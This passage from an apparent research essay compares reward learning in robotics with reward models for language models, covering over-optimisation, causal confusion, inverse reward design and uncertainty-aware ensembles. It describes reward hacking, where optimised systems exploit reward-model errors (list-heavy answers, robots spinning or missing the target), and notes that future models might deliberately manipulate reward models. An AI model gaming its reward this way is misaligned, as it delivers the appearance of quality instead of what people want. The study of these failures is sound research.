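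Applied literally to every weight that training adjusts, though, the argument would rule out reward models that have worked in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with up to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons. At 3.3 bits per parameter, the largest would have needed about 10 billion bits, roughly 100,000 times what the comparisons could supply. The reward models were still good enough to improve a language model's answers.

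Not every value of every weight is equally likely before the first answer arrives, so a better count of the bits needed for a single weight is log₂(range still plausible / precision needed), which is zero if the range is already narrow enough. Pretraining on text may narrow these ranges considerably. A network that predicts text well has learned to tell a polite reply from a rude one and a relevant reply from an irrelevant one, so the comparisons may only have to indicate which of these distinctions people care about. The effective dimension of the problem is the number of directions still uncertain after pretraining. If preferences differed along just 50 directions in the 4,096-dimensional space, the total would fall to about 170 bits.

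The effective dimension of human preferences about text is an empirical question, and the evidence from Gao and colleagues is indirect. Their reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same data didn't help, but a single pass over four times as much data did, so the models lacked information rather than training steps. If the data requirement scaled with the number of parameters, the largest model would have needed about a thousand times as much data as the smallest. Instead, the larger models needed about as much data as the smaller ones, as one would expect if the effective dimension were far below the parameter count. But 2,000 comparisons is still more than a hundred times what the robots needed, and Gao and colleagues warn that some of their other internal results contradicted the finding about size.

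Recovering the weights may also be the wrong target, since developers want good answers and can tolerate errors in weights that never affect them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, count on that basis. They imagine a large set of answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers and carries no information about the rest, so the best policy is to choose a good answer from among those 2M. The expected gain over an average answer is then at most

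σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of answers relevant to any one prompt, a rough measure of how far the comparisons generalise. With p at 0.1, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 4.9 for a million. Modest amounts of data can therefore go a long way, and later data adds little.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain achieved with noiseless labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The theory also assumes that knowing one answer's reward gives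 no information about another's, which poorly describes a network that generalises.

### When the right feature is missing

As the case of the quieter motion showed, more answers do not help if the feature that matters is missing. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to care about clearance or speed, but the person cares only about keeping the cup close to the table. Every question offers one motion with a unit more clearance and another with a unit more speed. The person always picks the lower motion, which is equally likely to be either one.

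These answers look like coin tosses to the robot. Each choice of the clearer motion multiplies the odds in favour of the clearance hypothesis by 2.7, and each choice of the faster motion divides them by the same amount. If 100 answers split 53 to 47 for the clearer motion, the odds on clearance are 2.7 to the power of six, or about 400 to 1, and the robot's belief in clearance is 0.998. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, will happen about 62 per cent of the time, so the robot will usually end up almost certain of one hypothesis, and which one depends only on chance.

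Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a similar cup-and-table case to argue that keeping a probability distribution over rewards isn't enough, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. Their remedy is to have the robot also infer β, the person's reliability:

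P(w, β | input) ∝ P(input | w, β) · p(w, β)

A β of zero describes someone who acts at random, and a large β describes someone who nearly always does what is best. The inferred β rises if some w explains the person's behaviour well and falls if every w explains it badly. Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the feature set is incomplete. In the example, β = 0 gives each answer a probability of 0.5, which makes the 53–47 split about 8,000 times more likely than the clearance hypothesis does with β = 1. The robot would learn not to put much trust in either of its hypotheses, and could change its behaviour less as a result. Bobu and colleagues built versions for demonstrations and for pushes, and tried them on a robot arm with seven joints.

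A low β could mean either a missing feature or a careless person, since both make the answers look random. Bobu and colleagues also expect missing features to be harder to detect in hypothesis spaces richer than the small ones they tested, because some combination of features will explain almost any single correction and the robot will treat the remainder as slight noise. Only a large and varied set of inputs would then reveal the missing feature. This bears directly on language models, since a neural network with millions of parameters is an extreme case of a rich space. A good fit to the comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the network has found the right features.

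### Robots that learn their own features

Roboticists gave up hand-chosen features in stages. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues kept the features but no longer assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of them. Instead, they modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs are likely to have similar outputs. They tested this on a version of mini-golf with eight targets, where people differed over which targets they wanted the robot to hit. The Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot to express these preferences, while a weighted sum would need several features, such as the distance to each target.

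This approach preserves the robot's uncertainty about the reward, so the robot can still choose questions by information gain. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues report that it learned from less data than the alternatives they tried. It needs more computation per question, and the engineer still has to supply a short list of features. The researchers rejected neural networks because so many extra parameters would make active querying either impractical or pointless. So in 2020, some of the people developing these methods agreed with the objectors about what would happen at scale.

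*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) adds a learned feature to four hand-coded driving features. A small neural network computes the new feature from the car's position, speed, heading and distance from another car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, 70 for training and 30 for selecting among trained networks, and then another 75 as a test. The learned feature improved the prediction of people's choices by 2 to 21 per cent for 14 of the 15 participants. The exception was the participant whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The learned feature also differed from person to person, which suggests that the similar rewards in Sadigh and colleagues' driving study were partly due to coarse features.

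This took about 100 answers per person instead of 15. That is still modest for a network with around 600 adjustable parameters, which would need 2,000 bits according to the counting argument, so the parameter count can greatly overstate the data required even without pretraining. Katz and colleagues also had to change how they chose questions. Choosing them by information gain had produced pairs such as a car that repeatedly crashes and a car that leaves the road and reverses. These pairs are informative about the weights on known features but poorly suited to finding subtle preferences that nobody has named. The researchers instead showed people the best trajectories under two likely but different sets of weights.

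Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, removed the predefined features. Their reward is a neural network that takes the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects as input. In simulation, 15 artificial users taught an arm to carry coffee either close to a table or around a laptop, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The method performed about as well as a version of Jeon and colleagues' framework that had all the relevant features, and significantly better than three other methods that learned without features.

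Six interactions can provide more information than the counting argument suggests, because the one-bit limit applies only to comparisons. A demonstration is a whole path. Mehta and Losey's program generates slightly deformed copies of each path and trains the network to score the person's original above all of them, so a single demonstration produces many comparisons without further effort from the person. This assumes that the person's path is better than its neighbours, which is reasonable for a smooth arm movement, where nearby alternatives are plausible but slightly worse. The method is harder to apply to text, because small random changes to a good paragraph mostly produce broken sentences, and training a reward model to reject those would do little to help it judge which of two sound answers is better.

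### Accurate on the comparisons, wrong about the goal

In these three studies, learned features worked but required more data or stronger assumptions. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where learned features fail. They trained neural reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, labelled without error using a known true reward. By the counting argument, that is enough to determine nearly 16,000 weights. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

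| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned-reward score: trained on learned / on true reward | Success rate: trained on learned / on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards predicted unseen comparisons very well, but robots trained on them behaved badly. Each reward scored the badly behaved robot higher than the well-behaved one, so the problem was the reward rather than the training that followed.

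In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The distance between spoon and mouth and the signed difference between their positions therefore rose and fell together, and a reward based on either predicted the comparisons equally well. The network relied on the signed difference, so the learned reward kept increasing after the spoon passed the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data.

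Counting bits doesn't reveal this problem. A comparison on which both candidate features agree can't show which one matters, as with the uninformative pair in the cups example, and 50,000 such comparisons are no better than one for telling the features apart. The data has to include cases where the candidates disagree, which are often cases no sensible robot or person would produce.

Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, and performance improved almost steadily. Larger networks did not reliably help. Errors in the labels made the resulting robot perform much worse, even though the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, and some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about the food, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because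 the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply when they added one hand-made input indicating whether the robot had scratched successfully. The network could not learn that feature from the raw inputs, although they contained all the necessary information.

### What optimisation does to an incomplete reward

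Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's reward depends on only J of them, where J < L, and limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing together. They prove that if the machine settles on a state that maximizes its reward, each omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because reducing an omitted attribute frees resources to increase one that the reward includes.

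Whether this is disastrous depends on two more conditions. The first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This roughly holds when further increases in each attribute become less valuable or harder to achieve. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, when both conditions hold, continued optimisation will push the person's utility below any given level.

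Suppose a person values clearance a and smoothness b, with utility −e^(−a) − e^(−b), and that a + b can't exceed zero. The robot's reward counts only clearance. The robot starts at a = −2 and b = 2, where utility is −7.5. As it trades smoothness for clearance, utility rises to −2 when both reach zero, then falls to −20 at a = 3 and b = −3. Utility keeps falling without limit if the robot continues, while the robot's reward keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the system optimises, total utility eventually falls below its starting point.

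The theorem applies whether a reward omits one attribute out of four or one out of a million, so adding features gives no protection unless they come to cover every attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in its reward is a real gain, but it is difficult to avoid side effects on things that nobody has listed. Or the person can keep revising the reward to count whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement as long as those attributes matter more than the omitted ones, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

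A reward can also fail when no feature is missing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. The paper proves that if the learned reward gives even slight credit to a step on the way to the goal, the agent can maximize that reward by staying at that step forever. People could easily introduce this error when they compare short clips, by preferring the one in which the robot's hand is closer to the cup.

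Gao and colleagues measured what happens in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and watched the gold score. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

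best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a sets the initial gain and b sets how soon the gain reverses. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and declines from there even though the reward model keeps giving higher scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000, so it was a real prediction over that range.

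Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage from over-optimisation. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Other researchers have tried to limit the damage with ensembles of reward models.

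Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as answer length, and correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation.

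Aouad and colleagues also advise when to stop optimizing. In their theory, the gain is also at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence, so letting K exceed about log(pM) brings no benefit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this threshold by only about 2.3. They have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training a language model.

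### Did the small-scale warning predict the large-scale failure?

The low-dimensional results agree well qualitatively with those from language models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's curves rise and then fall, and Gao and colleagues describe them as very similar to their own. The robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments scored well on familiar cases, then moved into situations where a misleading feature no longer correlated with the goal. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their curves to the same process. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

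The decline in true reward also rules out a simpler explanation, that the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. In that case, selecting for high scores would produce smaller gains than expected but would never reduce the true reward. A decline requires a more systematic error, such as a missing or mistaken feature.

However, this hardly counts as a successful prediction by robotics. Gao and colleagues note that people had often observed over-optimisation before anyone measured it carefully, and the general idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, usually known as Goodhart's law, is much older. The theorem also describes a somewhat different situation, in which a designer has left out an attribute that competes for resources with the ones that remain. Nobody removes attributes from a neural reward model,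 which takes the whole answer as input, and an answer can often become more accurate and more polite at once. The closest equivalent to an omitted attribute is a quality that raters can't see, such as whether a citation is genuine. Gao and colleagues' experiment excludes such cases because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

The small robot experiments were also a poor guide to what would help with language models. Tien and colleagues found that larger networks did not reliably help, whereas Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models steadily reduced over-optimisation. Tien and colleagues also found that a reward's accuracy on new comparisons was a bad indicator of how it would behave under optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on new comparisons are about equally robust, whatever their size and the amount of data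 used to train them. One likely reason for the difference is that Gao and colleagues drew their training comparisons from the same language model they later optimised, while Tien and colleagues' robots followed trajectories far from those in the training data.

Predictions from one generation of language models to the next may have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues judged that the models of 2022 could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could do so.

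## Did uncertainty about the reward survive in language-model training?

The reward models that Tien and colleagues trained did not indicate how well the training data supported their scores. A robot with a probability distribution over rewards has such an indication, whereas standard RLHF has only the drift penalty. Later methods that try to restore some measure of uncertainty reduce over-optimisation, but they tend to fail in the unfamiliar cases where a robot's uncertainty was most useful.

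### What a robot could do with a full distribution

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function an engineer writes as only evidence about what the engineer wants. The reward is good evidence about the situations the engineer had in mind and poor evidence about others. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test area contains no lava, and she never thinks about it.

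Write w̃ for the weights that Alice wrote down and w for the weights she really wants. A robot that follows w̃ in the test area produces certain feature values on average, φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write down w̃ if the resulting behaviour is good by her true standard:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

This is the noisy-choice model again, except that Alice is choosing among reward functions instead of motions. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about what she wants:

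P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) · P(w) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. Each term requires working out how the robot would behave under a different reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum. One of their approximations treats Alice's reward as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour in the test area.

No path through the test area touches lava, so the lava entry is zero in φ̃ and in every alternative included in Z(w), and the weight on lava drops out of the calculation. If the robot began with independent beliefs about each terrain, its belief about lava does not change, however sure it becomes about grass.

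The robot also has to take its uncertainty into account when it plans. Suppose it thinks lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. A short route crosses one square of lava and earns 5 plus the lava weight, while a detour earns 3. The short route earns 5 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward drives through the lava. When the reward is a weighted sum, maximising its average is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among weights sampled from its belief. The short route earns −5 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

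They tested this in a simulated grid where lava covered 5 per cent of the new map and none of the old one. The cautious robot avoided the lava, while a robot that followed Alice's reward exactly as written drove into it. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training and disagreed afterwards, because the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. The sensors were much like the two correlated distances that misled Tien and colleagues' feeding robot.

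In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 sensor readings for each square. It still tended to avoid lava, because rewards that penalised lava-like readings fitted Alice's choice as well as rewards that didn't. The robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A language model's reward has a similar problem, because a network turns the text into features before the last layer scores it.

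Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning for the worst case would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. The method is also vulnerable to misspecification. The experiments involved no human designers, so the results show how well the inference works when its assumptions about the designer hold.

### What takes its place in a large network

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes the usual ways of approximating this distribution in a large network.

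The most common way to estimate uncertainty about the reward is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure the spread of their scores. Training full copies takes a lot of compute, so many researchers share one network and train several small output layers or several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the network's existing layers. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites research in which LoRA ensembles protected against reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward's errors, better than ensembles of output layers did. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less compute, runs one network several times with different units switched off at random.

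A Laplace approximation starts from the best-fitting weights and places a bell curve around them, which is wide in directions where the data says little. Researchers often apply it only to the last layer, where the reward is w·h(x,y). In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a score is

u(x,y) = √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h), with H = κI + sum over comparisons of (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the last-layer activations for the chosen and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and κ sets how narrow the initial belief is. H measures how much the compared answers have differed in each direction. With κ = 1, an answer that lies one unit along some direction has an uncertainty of 1 if no compared answers have differed in that direction. The uncertainty falls to 0.1 after 99 comparisons in which the two answers differ by one unit in that direction.

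This is similar to how the robot handled lava, except that the features are learned rather than chosen. The belief stays wide wherever the data provides no evidence. But if the network produces the same activity for a misleading answer as for a good one, u will be equally low for both, just as the classifier mistook lava for the target.

Other researchers train a reward model to output a variance alongside its score. *RewardUQ* classes this variance as a measure of noise in people's answers, which is different from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 that people will prefer one summary to another. People may be divided, in which case more labels won't change the number, or the model may have learned nothing about such summaries. If every member of an ensemble gives 0.5, people are probably divided, but if half the members give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the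 model probably lacks data. A variance fitted to noisy answers can be small where the model has seen no data, so it can't replace the robot's belief.

### The first test on text

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether the uncertainty estimates from ensembles of fine-tuned language models track the models' errors. They made several copies of one pretrained language model and gave each a new random output layer. They then fine-tuned all of each copy's weights on its own random half of a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

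They first used the ensemble to decide which comparisons to learn from. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the human label for the one that looked most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One selection rule chose the comparison on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. Another picked a member at random and followed its highest predicted reward. A simpler baseline chose the comparison whose predicted probability was nearest to 0.5. With reward models of 417 million parameters, none of these rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

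This could have happened because the uncertainty estimates were poor or because all the comparisons were about equally useful. To separate the two explanations, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it to generate artificial labels. Because they knew the true probability behind every label, they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. They tested ensembles of different sizes and models of between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose with the number of ensemble members, from 0.25 with three to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. At that maximum, disagreement accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

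The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so that when it gave a probability of 0.7, people agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Its probabilities reflected how often it would be wrong overall, but it was poor at identifying which cases it would get wrong through lack of data, which is what Alice's robot would have needed to do to stay off the lava.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to what the model already knows, which also leaves the copies similar to one another. If so, pretraining helps a reward model learn from few comparisons but makes it harder to tell what those comparisons leave uncertain. This would also fit the better results that Christiano and colleagues got using disagreement on simulated robots and Atari games,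 where they trained the reward models from scratch. By Gleave and Irving's count, using disagreement improved learning in about three-quarters of those tasks.

They also say that researchers had developed more sophisticated methods of choosing comparisons, but these were hard to scale and had worked only in low-dimensional environments. They cite two papers for this, including Sadigh and colleagues' driving study. So researchers working on language models knew of the robot result, judged that they could not use it directly, and tested the nearest practical substitute, which failed.

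The test was limited to a single task, and the program could only select from existing pairs of summaries, whereas Sadigh and colleagues' program generated its own comparisons. The reward models were also weak. Even with the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model matched people's choices on about 62 per cent of new comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so better selection could show only a small advantage. Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might give adequate estimates of uncertainty.

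### Ensembles against over-optimisation

An uncertainty estimate too rough for choosing comparisons may still be good enough to stop a language model from exploiting its reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in Gao and colleagues' setting. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and five smaller reward models as the ensemble. The five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, but in different orders and with different randomly initialised output layers. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree.

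They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The choice matters in cases like these, which use invented scores:

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Poor, and one model overrates it | 7, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −0.3 |
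| Poor, and all models overrate it | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

The lowest score and the variance penalty both rank the sound answer above the one that a single model scored too highly, but the mean does not. No way of combining the scores helps if all five models make the same mistake.

With best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule, even when choosing from 12,500 answers. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. With an ensemble of 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules improved on the final gold score of a single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty.

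Coste and colleagues used the same kind of ensemble that had disappointed Gleave and Irving, but the task was easier because optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, where a single model's errors are likely to be large. When they trained against the mean of five models with noisy labels, the variance among the models rose by a factor of about 2.5, so the disagreement was a warning sign. When they added a variance penalty to the reward, the variance rose by only about 20 per cent.

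In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's explanation more directly. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, so they could compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue, used human comparisons. The third rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with their source.

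On familiar data, the 25 reward models for a given size and task were almost equally accurate. But on the human-comparison tasks, when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Ensembles also worked better when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task with the largest models, the chosen summary beat the starting model's in 85.3 per cent of cases with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent with an ensemble whose members did not. A larger reward model, not people, judged these comparisons.

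The comparison supports the view that shared pretraining limits an ensemble's diversity. It gives less support to the idea that ensembles work by measuring uncertainty, because the simple mean usually did as well as the cautious rules or better. Much of the benefit in these experiments seems to have come from averaging out individual errors, whereas a robot that maximised its average reward would still have driven through the lava.

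Eisenstein and colleagues also found mistakes that the whole ensemble shared. After training for helpfulness, about 50 per cent of answers were written as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When models were trained for factuality, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer chances for error. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements.

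The lists are the closest equivalent to lava in these experiments. The comparisons provided almost no evidence about whether people like lists, so a robot with a weight for lists would have remained uncertain about it. But the reward models all extrapolated to list-heavy answers in a similar way, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low. Training can move a language model far from the data used to train the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles underestimate uncertainty there, although they estimate it well for close decisions.

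### A zero point for caution

Caution also requires a common reference point for the candidate rewards, an issue that came up in both fields. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that worst-case planning depends on where the zero of each candidate reward is set, because adding a constant to one reward can change which is the worst case, even though it leaves that reward's ranking of behaviours unchanged. They got the best results by using the average behaviour from the training environment as the reference.

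In reward models trained on comparisons, too, only differences between scores affect the fit. If one model scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, they agree on how much better the first answer is, but their scores for each answer differ by 4. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and says that researchers often overlook it.

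The problem transfers because it follows from the shared mathematics, regardless of the number of features. There is little sign that language-model researchers learned of it from robotics. Eisenstein and colleagues do not cite *Inverse Reward Design*, although they thank Anca Dragan, who co-wrote it, for discussions. Coste and colleagues cite optimisation textbooks and research on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets as sources for their cautious rules. Researchers in the two fields seem to have developed similar methods independently.

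### How the drift penalty compares

The drift penalty and an uncertainty penalty both discourage a language model from favoring unfamiliar answers just because they score highly. The drift penalty measures unfamiliarity by how unlikely the starting model was to give an answer, while the uncertainty penalty measures it by how much the reward models disagree. The formula behind DPO multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the weight on the drift penalty. Suppose λ = 1 and two answers both have an average score of 2. The reward models agree about the first, but their scores for the second have a variance of 4. With the drift penalty alone, exp(r/λ) is 7.4 for both answers. If the reward also subtracts half the variance, exp(r/λ) stays at 7.4 for the first answer and falls to 1 for the second.

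Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this is a drawback, because developers want a model to move away from its starting point when they can be confident that the move is an improvement. Coste and colleagues found that, without an ensemble, they needed a drift penalty of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and this significantly reduced the final quality. With a cautious ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of quality.

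Staying near the starting model doesn't guarantee that the reward is accurate, either. It helps more when people have compared that model's own answers, but developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task, people compared answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, while the model in training was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Even answers typical of the small model could therefore be unfamiliar to the reward model.

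The drift penalty has an advantage when every reward model is wrong in the same way, since it limits how far the language model moves from its starting point whatever the scores are. But it limits some harmful changes only weakly. If a model goes from using lists in 8 per cent of its answers to using them in 50 per cent, the KL divergence need only be about 0.6, roughly the same as for picking the best of four answers. A change of style that affects every topic can incur only a small penalty, because the starting model already uses the new style fairly often.

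Neither penalty can replace the other. Disagreement among reward models helps catch errors they don't share, and the drift penalty limits the effect of the errors they do share. The robot stayed uncertain about lava because it lacked evidence, and neither penalty reliably preserves that kind of uncertainty.

### Better estimates, and a judge for doubtful cases

More recent work has focused on improving the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles of output layers, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout, and the Laplace approximation on the last layer. It starts from Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions that other developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Its main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones.

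The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The last-layer approximation scored highest in most settings but scored below an ensemble of output layers on one of the three training datasets. Methods that keep the network fixed depended heavily on starting from a model already trained to predict preferences. When they started from a generic language model, they did worse than methods that adjust the whole network. Gains diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

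This result is encouraging for the robotics approach because the method that most often performed best keeps a distribution over weights on fixed features. However, it first needed a network that had learned suitable features from millions of comparisons. *RewardUQ* also evaluates the estimates only on a standard set of comparisons. It doesn't train a language model against the estimates, so it can't show whether they would have caught the lists.

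A system can also use an estimate of uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two answers directly, which avoids the problem of the zero point. Its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, the kind of model that Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues had used for mini-golf, and the model's uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues took this kind of layer from research on classification. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before judging.

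On RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of answers, sending the uncertain pairs worked better than sending the same number at random:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, sending uncertain pairs | Accuracy, sending random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but sending those pairs still gave higher accuracy than sending random ones when running time was equal. In about 540 seconds, the system reached 90.6 per cent with uncertain pairs and 89.1 per cent with random ones. On a harder test, sending 44 per cent of the pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0 per cent to 81.9 per cent when they were chosen by uncertainty, and to 77.1 per cent when they were chosen at random. The uncertainty estimates therefore helped predict where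 the reward model would fail, which Gleave and Irving's ensembles had done only weakly.

The benefit was less clear when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the trained model won 28.1 per cent of comparisons without the judge and 29.8 per cent when the judge decided the most uncertain 18 per cent of training pairs. But sending the judge about 6 per cent of pairs, chosen at random, lowered the win rate to 26.5 per cent. Random calls to a more accurate judge should not make training worse, so chance variation may be as large as the improvement.

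Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the most important use of a robot's uncertainty to be asking its designer follow-up questions. Xu and colleagues instead have another language model act as the judge, so an error shared by the judge and the reward model would go uncorrected. They suggest also sending the most uncertain pairs to human raters.

All of these language-model results come from research experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues worked at Google, and several of Xu's co-authors at Amazon, but neither paper describes training a commercial model or using reward uncertainty in one. *RewardUQ* notes that in 2026 most approaches still rely on a single reward estimate.

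## Does choosing the questions actively still pay with language models?

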